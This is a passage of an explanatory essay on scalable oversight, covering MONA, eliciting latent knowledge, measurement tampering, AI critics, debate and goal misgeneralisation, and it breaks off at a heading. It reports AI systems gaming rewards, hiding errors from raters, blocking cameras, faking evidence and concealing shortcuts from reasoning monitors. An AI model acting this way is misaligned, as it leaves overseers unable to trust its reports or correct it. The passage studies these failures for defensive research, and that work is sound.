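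Bansal and colleagues had a perfect simulator because their wholesaler existed only in software. They restored the business to a morning late in an earlier run and had a model run the rest of the 90 days four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. All the attempts had the same history and faced the same random events, so luck couldn't explain the differences in profit.

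They then tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. It cancelled its protection of customers about once per 90-day run, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained version. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of that improvement was $1,133, so the gain is uncertain. Protecting customers also made the model buy a lot of expensive emergency stock, because it hadn't learned to order far enough ahead. Practice with delayed results clearly changed what the model did, but the business still lost money. The training also relied on rewinding the business, which isn't possible with a real company or patient.

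### Judging steps instead of results

A judge can also score each step as the policy takes it. Judging keeps much of its advantage over producing when each step has its own standard of correctness, as a line in a proof does. For a step in a business plan, the judge still has to forecast whether it will help, and may reject a strange step that would have proved useful later.

Scoring steps also doesn't stop a policy from combining acceptable steps into a bad plan. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases, which another model scored for correctness, and then wrote a program, which was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. Training credited the first step with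 the second step's reward, which reinforced writing easy tests.

### Approving only what the judge can foresee

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it removes that credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards,

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

reward now + the judge's approval.

The approval is the judge's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the judge beforehand. On the programming problems, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same scores for each step. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that it hadn't written.

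They also had a model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

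The hints returned when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its success to score the rewritten application, which again rewarded hinting at nationality in the text. MONA therefore conflicts with RLHS. Farquhar and colleagues argue that showing judges the consequences may reduce flattery but can reward schemes that take several steps. MONA doesn't address flattery, because a rater who likes a flattering answer will approve it. A developer worried about both problems would need another way to help judges evaluate single answers.

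MONA keeps the evaluation advantage as far as the judge can foresee consequences. The judge has to see why the next step would help, but doesn't have to invent the plan. In a stricter version, the judge approves a step only if they could complete the rest of the task themselves, which gives up most of the advantage. Developers could instead consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. That would allow more ambitious plans, but the judge would have to trust forecasts they couldn't make themselves.

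MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good ideas that nobody recognises in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players at first thought was a blunder. Giving up such moves would be needless in Go, where the rules determine the winner and a defeat harms nobody. But on a power grid, an action that no engineer understands may be brilliant or disastrous, and it may be worthwhile to give up the brilliant ones to avoid the disastrous ones. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

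MONA could reduce an agent's ability much more if the judge is imperfect. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small grid world where an agent can earn extra reward by blocking a camera. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval eliminated it and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath used a trained model to give the approval, the best run still showed no cheating, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original, so too little training probably explains much of the failure. It is still unknown how much ability an agent would lose under MONA with a realistic judge and full training.

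## Judging outcomes through evidence the agent can shape

The agent in Heath's grid world could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. Any judge who doesn't see an outcome directly has a similar problem. If someone judges whether a room is clean from a photograph, for example, the cleaner may have chosen the angle. Overseers learn about much of an AI's work through logs, screenshots, test results and the AI's own summaries, all of which the AI often helps to produce.

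Judges who are excellent at recognising good outcomes can still fail when they see only evidence that the agent can shape. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early case in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked to them like grasping.

### The guarded vault

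The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI protects a diamond from thieves by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after any given sequence of actions. Another searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

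Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The footage is the same, so both get the top score, and the search will return whichever it finds first. Stopping a skilled thief may take dozens of correct moves, while putting up a picture takes one. Harder tasks therefore favor faking over doing the task, provided the AI is capable enough to fake.

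To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to account for the picture in front of the camera. It therefore has the information its overseers need, and the problem is getting it to report that information. ARC describes the goal as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer.

Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One answers from the AI's internal information, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when the footage misleads people. People can't label those cases correctly, so more labels of the same kind don't help.

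Training might still produce the honest reporter, but ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. In early 2022, it awarded $70,000 to eight people for their proposals. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved.

### Looking good and being good

Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF rewards under partial observation, where the policy sees the whole situation but the judge sees only part of it. Let G(s) be the real value of a course of events s, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the judge gives to s′ after seeing the evidence o. Training then rewards

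the sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′),

which is how good the events look rather than G(s), how good they are. The judge overestimates s when the first number is higher and underestimates it when the second is. Compared with the policy that is really best, a trained policy can go wrong in two ways:

- In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the policy by more on average, and the policy looks better as a result.
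- In overjustification, the judge underestimates the policy by less on average, but the real results are worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt loses 5. The assistant can also add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way loses one more point because the rater dislikes it.

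The rater sees only the log. If the assistant hides a failure, the log looks the same as if it had stopped after the driver. Suppose the rater considers these two explanations equally likely. A log that doesn't mention CUDA then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, although a hidden failure is really worth −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but is really worth 3. The table also covers an installation that seldom works and a more suspicious rater:

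| | Stop after the driver | Try CUDA and log errors | Try CUDA and hide errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: real value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| The same, as it looks to the rater | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: real value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| The same, as it looks to the rater | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop after the driver, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so training teaches it to make an open attempt that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is called overjustification.

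With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once the rater's suspicion exceeds five-sixths. But when CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the assistant won't learn to stop, however suspicious the rater is. A hidden attempt always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

Lang and colleagues considered the case where the evidence depends only on what happened, with no random noise. They proved that if RLHF prefers another policy to the one that is really best, the preferred policy must show at least one of the two faults. The rater in this theory already knows exactly what each outcome is worth, so better judgement of outcomes wouldn't help.

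The training algorithm can sometimes correct for the rater's limited view if it is given what the rater believes after seeing each log. This correction produced the best policy in three of four toy cases. It failed in the first case in the table because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the rater's choices can't show which of the two the rater prefers. In practice, developers also don't know exactly what their raters believe.

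### What a judge cannot certify

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) derives a more general limit from the principle that a judge can't respond to a difference it doesn't perceive. If a real diamond and a picture of one produce identical footage, a judge relying only on the footage must reach the same verdict for both, however carefully it studies the footage.

The same principle limits what tests can show about a model. Suppose a judge can distinguish 16 shades of grey. A model that distinguishes only eight will treat some shades as identical that the judge can tell apart, and it will fail if the judge tests both members of such a pair. A model that distinguishes 256 shades can sort them into the judge's 16 and answer exactly as a 16-shade model would. Passing therefore shows that the model distinguishes at least 16 shades, but not how many more. Testing the model harder doesn't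 change this, although a judge that distinguishes more shades could establish a higher minimum.

Mahran's result assumes that a model's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. A judge is certain to expose a weaker model only if it tests every relevant pair of inputs and no single answer would be acceptable for both inputs in a pair. The proof that a stronger model can pass as a weaker one assumes that every question has an acceptable answer, and it shows only that some way of passing exists. To pass in practice, the model would have to know how the judge perceives inputs and work out the right replies. Distinguishing two inputs is also only part of being able to do a task.

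The result means that a developer who relies only on a model's behaviour to argue that it can't do something dangerous has to assume the model was cooperating. It doesn't predict that models will hide abilities.

### Detecting tampered measurements

If an AI's internal activity reflects the difference between a real diamond and a picture of one, researchers may be able to use that activity to detect tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four datasets. One consists of short Python programs in which a list represents the vault and contains an object called `Diamond`. Three measurements check whether anything in the list is shiny enough, whether anything is hard enough, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list. In one program, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock,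 and other lines of code rig the remaining two measurements.

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to use the model's internal activity to tell real successes from faked ones, without correct labels for the cases where tampering was possible. One method relied on botched tampering, which can make the measurements disagree. If the hardness check passes but the shininess check fails, something odd has probably happened. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the model's internal activity in such cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good.

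Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On stories about an AI that might fake its profits to fool an auditor, the classifier trained on failed tampering attempts did best but was far from perfect.

In the most realistic collection, the task was to tell whether a function was correct or merely passed its tests. For example, a function that should add x and y but returns 2 × x passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The specialised methods did worse than the simple baselines on this task. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models, which were poor at predicting both the test results and whether the functions were correct, so the methods had little knowledge to extract.

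These results are now mostly of historical interest. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and the researchers themselves built the faked successes into the data. No model had learned through training to tamper, let alone in ways that such classifiers miss.

### When training changes the written reasoning

Overseers of current models often have another kind of evidence, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A statement such as "I'll just make the test pass" reveals that the model is taking a shortcut, so developers may be tempted to penalise such statements. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

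After the penalty, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the unmentioned ones, so the drop in open discussion was poor evidence that the model was behaving better. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

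This is one training run at one company, but it fits Lang's account well. The penalty depended on the evidence, and training changed the evidence more than it changed the behaviour.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

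### Adding sensors the agent can't reach

Banks don't rely on a single camera, and an AI's overseers needn't either. Suppose a vault has a camera, a set of scales and a probe that measures how quickly an object conducts heat, which diamond does far better than ordinary stone:

| What is in the vault | Camera | Scales | Heat probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond | Diamond | Correct weight | Fast |
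| A stone of the same weight | Stone | Correct weight | Slow |
| Nothing | Empty | Zero | No reading |

If the agent controls the camera feed, it can show the judge a diamond no matter what is in the vault. A judge who also reads the scales can detect an empty vault but not a stone that weighs the same as the diamond, though the heat probe would reveal the stone. Mahran proves more generally that an agent that controls one source of evidence can use it to pass off one situation as another only if every other source gives the same reading for both. Even a second camera with the same view would expose the fake if the agent couldn't control that feed too.

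The rule assumes that the judge compares the readings and that the agent doesn't tamper with the other sources. The second assumption is harder to ensure. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each of three unrelated sensors, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. But the extra sensors add very little protection if all three send their data through a computer that the agent can break into one time in ten.

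Developers can also keep some sensors out of training, so that the policy gets no reward for fooling them. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests that this would work best when developers hold out whole kinds of data, chosen so that learning to fake the sensors used in training doesn't help the policy fake the others. A developer might train on video, for example, and check the results with scales. But if the developer keeps retraining until the scale readings also look right, the scales have in effect become part of the training.

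### Rejecting what the agent can't demonstrate

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposes discarding any of an AI's alignment research that people can't rigorously evaluate, much as the overseers in his earlier example rejected code that relied on an unproven prime. This makes bluffing less rewarding, but such a strict judge also resembles the very suspicious rater in the installation example, who taught the assistant to make a pointless attempt because stopping looked like a cover-up. A strict judge will get more evidence, but the agent will produce some of it instead of doing useful work. Strictness also doesn't help if the agent can fake the evidence the judge demands.

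Lang and colleagues mention a compromise that mixes easy, partial checks with laborious, complete ones. In the case where CUDA installs half the time and the rater is 50% suspicious, logging errors would score better than hiding them if the rater inspected the computer itself after more than two-thirds of the jobs. If the assistant lost another 17 points for each hidden failure the rater found, inspecting just over a tenth of the jobs would be enough. Both figures depend on a thorough inspection revealing the truth, as it usually does for software installation.

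### Reading a model's internal states

The remaining option is to look inside the model, as Roger and colleagues tried to do. Early experiments at OpenAI compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it would point out when asked. A large difference would have meant that the model knew about many problems it wasn't reporting. Leike was fairly encouraged that the difference was surprisingly small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink as models got bigger.

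Researchers now have more direct methods, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes in a model's internal activity affect what it later writes and uses this to translate the activity into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards much of the noise and more reliably reveals the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, though they call the result preliminary.

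According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has struggled to fully explain how a model works. It has made better progress on tools that turn internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Even a better tool would be more useful for detecting tampering than for ruling it out. Mahran shows that if a readout differs between two situations, the model must represent them differently. If the readout is the same, the tool may have missed a difference in how the model represents them. A readout that mentions a picture in front of the camera is therefore a good reason to inspect the vault, but a readout that doesn't mention one is much weaker evidence that the diamond is there.

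If developers penalise the model when a monitor raises an alarm, they may repeat Google's accident, this time by teaching the model to represent its shortcuts in a way the monitor can't read. They can reduce this risk by using the monitor's readouts only for monitoring and investigation, but then they can't use them as a training signal.

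## Whether AI assistance can strengthen the judge

Developers who can't yet read a model's knowledge directly can train the model to report some of it. An AI critic, like Leike's bug-finder, gives the judge specific claims to check, which might restore the judge's advantage on work that people can't assess alone.

### Critics that point out flaws

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more flaws.

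Many of the extra flaws were minor, and the contractors might have accepted criticisms that were wrong. To check for this, the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Contractors found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so help barely changed the proportion of invalid criticisms. But the task took people about ten minutes at most, and Leike suggests in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the contractors may not have been very careful.

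OpenAI next trained a critic to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They used these programs to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each program. When the mistakes in the code were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

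The CriticGPT experiment showed that a critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also invents more. This trade-off is likely to persist in later models, although today's are much better at both writing and reviewing code. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors working without a critic gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because the critic was used to select which answers people rechecked, but that selection is useful in itself.

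But RLHF depends on the judge's verdict, and finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Someone who reads five plausible complaints about a correct program may wrongly reject it. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a test in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them. They did slightly better with a critic, but the difference could have been noise.

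Leike's team also tried making a model's answers easier to check. A small model learned to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, while an honest model and a "sneaky" one were each trained to convince it that their solutions were right. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately and more quickly. Ordinary training for correct answers made people's judgements less accurate. But the clearer model was much worse at solving the problems than ordinary training could have made it.

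### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't mention

A critic can help only with the flaws it reports. To find out how many it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways:

- The model estimated the probability that each answer was flawed, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate.
- The model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious it was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

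If selecting answers by the probabilities works better than selecting them by the criticisms, the model is detecting problems it doesn't put into words. This happened with summaries, but on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where a program checked the criticisms, selecting by the criticisms worked better.

A gap doesn't prove that a model is concealing anything. The model might recognise the style of a contractor who often writes poor summaries without knowing what is wrong with this one. Leike writes that OpenAI later struggled to find a clear example of the problem, even in a code dataset made for the purpose. That is reassuring about the models of 2022, but Saunders and colleagues had trained their models only to imitate human work, so nothing in that training rewarded leaving flaws out of critiques. A critic that had learned to please its judge might behave differently.

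### How a debate works

Developers can also reward an AI for exposing another AI's flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

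Suppose the judge asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either point but can check both. The debate doesn't cover beaches or prices, because each AI sticks to the line of argument most likely to win.

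Debate also gives the judge some evidence when nobody reports a flaw. Bob gains by exposing flaws in Alice's answer, so if Bob is capable and still can't name one, the answer is more likely to be sound. The judge learns much less when an ordinary critic finds nothing.

The theory makes this precise. If a judge can quickly check whether objection y defeats plan x, a debate with one objection can settle claims of the form

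there is some x such that, for every y, the judge still accepts x.

The judge has to consider only the x that Alice chose and the y that Bob chose. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and co-NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than both.

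Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half where her figure is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

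This result assumes that both AIs play perfectly, however much computing that takes. In practice, debate relies on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Their small experiment met that condition. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing genuine pixels to the judge, a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

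### Arguments too tangled to refute

Experiments with human debaters exposed the obfuscated arguments problem, which analyses assuming perfect play had missed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

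Prime numbers again provide an example. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits that nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

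Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. There, a dishonest debater could keep adding relevant claims that each had about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer was wrong. With ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all were true would be about one in a thousand. The debater could then use the false claims to support a false conclusion without knowing which ones were false.

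The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds the error only 1% of the time.

Leike replies that people could easily supervise the prime-number example, because an AI could explain the test and people would accept the result as evidence. He adds that recursive reward modelling isn't meant for tasks where judging is no easier than producing. This answers the example but concedes the general problem, so his plan depends on alignment research not containing too many arguments of this kind. If the problem were common, he expects it would show up as a gap between the flaws models detect and the flaws they state.

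### Making the prover locate the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
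4. Eventually they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points for errors in Bob's probabilities, but only if she correctly identifies their direction. Suppose she makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which Bob is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the error in the same way in the next round, he will typically be off by only one point, so hiding an error earns her very little.

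Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can hold its own on average without using vastly more computing power. For an honest prover to win, they need two assumptions. The AI must be able to answer every question its own argument raises, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most

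ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and someone concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, which gives a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims and fails whenever any one of them does, ρ is 10.

An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, so the method is designed to reject some good work rather than accept bad work, like Leike's overseers who reject code that relies on a number not proven to be prime. But many of the honest physics arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were long and depended on nearly every step, so the method could reject a lot of good work. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

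The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. The honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1 divided by ρ once for each round, so with a ρ of 4 and six rounds it is 1/4,096. Telling such a small score apart from a dishonest prover's takes a very precise estimator, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

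### Oversight as the ability gap widens

Theory can't establish how well real models supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A 400-point rating gap means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

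They then fitted lines relating general ability to success in each game, and used these to estimate the results of a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Five links that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of links, the estimates for a total gap of 400 points were:

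| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other methods may be misleading, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right 50% of the time. Success in all four games fell further as the gap widened.

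The researchers calculated these estimates from fitted lines without running the whole chain, and they instructed the models to deceive rather than training them to. Some of the detailed results are more encouraging than the overall ones. In debates on one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Stronger models won more often at hiding malicious code, but only because more of their hidden code worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss working malicious code from a stronger model than from a weaker one.

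### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate version, a critic (another copy of the strong model) also said whether it agreed and why. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones:

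| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
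| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the cases the judge decided correctly. The changes for the last two pairs are too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking both failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

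When the critic spoke once and nobody replied, the judge did as well as after a full debate and reached the same verdict at least 94% of the time. This fits poorly with the theory that debate gets its power from long exchanges. But the judge could see the full problem and answer, so there may have been little left for replies to uncover. Long exchanges might matter more for a codebase too large for the judge to read. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train any model against the judge, so their results don't show how well it would withstand such training.

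### Winning with true statements

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can influence the judge's other decisions. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge design is safe. The winner could make only true statements but pick examples that all make one contractor look careless, and the judge might remember this when awarding the next contract.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which one debater reports probabilities for the steps of a long calculation. The judge rejects a disputed report only if its error exceeds a set tolerance, so the debater can change its reports slightly to convey information about something unrelated and still win. Each report may reveal very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

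As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work. Their model shows that this kind of steering is possible but doesn't show that language models do it. Still, that possibility means a judge's accuracy on the question under debate doesn't fully measure whether the debate was safe.

### Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks

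Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with answers that researchers could check. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that his team had not made much progress on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks, which lack such answers, despite spending a good part of 2025 on it.

The team didn't really know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had trustworthy labels don't benefit from reasoning. Choosing the funnier of two jokes may be such a task, because people usually decide at once and further analysis wouldn't improve the choice much. Critics and debates help by giving the judge reasoning to check, so they would add little on such tasks.

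If that guess is right, the disappointing results are only weak evidence about tasks such as assessing a research plan, where reasoning clearly matters but trustworthy labels are scarce. Another possible explanation is that on fuzzy questions a critic's arguments mislead judges about as often as they inform them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a fuzzy task with reliable labels on which people do better when they think for longer. The results that Elasky and colleagues published a few months later can't show which explanation is right, because every answer they used was either right or wrong.

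## How a well-judged model behaves in situations nobody judged

Even a judge that scored every training answer correctly would constrain only the behaviour it scored. Two policies that behave identically in every training situation get identical scores, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose a policy makes one yes-or-no decision in each of 30 situations, and training covers 20 of them. A policy that gets all 20 right could handle the other ten in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, and the scores give no reason to prefer any of them. Which one the developer gets depends on the learning algorithm, which tends to favour simple rules.

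Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It could still get past the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal had not. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as an example of a model behaving well in training for the wrong reason.

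Better judging wouldn't have helped, because the reward was correct and anyone could see whether the agent had reached the coin. The researchers could have moved the coin around during training, but only if they had thought of it. Otherwise, someone could have kept watching the agent after training.

### Judging after deployment

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wants highly capable systems always to have some chance of being supervised, including after release. He accepts that generalisation has worked remarkably well so far. InstructGPT, for example, also learned to follow instructions in foreign languages. But he argues that developers who rely on generalisation have no way of knowing when it stops working.

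A reward model also has to generalise, since people judge only some of the answers it scores. Leike is more comfortable with this kind of generalisation because developers can have people judge a random sample of answers from all the tasks the system does, and that sample changes as the tasks change.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and does something harmful in one in 10,000. If reviewers check a random 1% of conversations, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful case on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. The developers can then retrain the chatbot on the situations where it went wrong. This works only if the reviewers recognise the harm and if a week of such harm is tolerable.

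Leike adds that developers have to detect distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, and update the reward model quickly enough to keep up. The policy itself can cause this shift. For instance, a chatbot that is good at comforting lonely people may attract many more of them before anyone has judged how it treats them. Leike also says that in high-stakes settings the policy has to avoid dangerous actions in new situations before it has had any feedback on them, which continued judging can't guarantee.

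### Why one irreversible action breaks the argument

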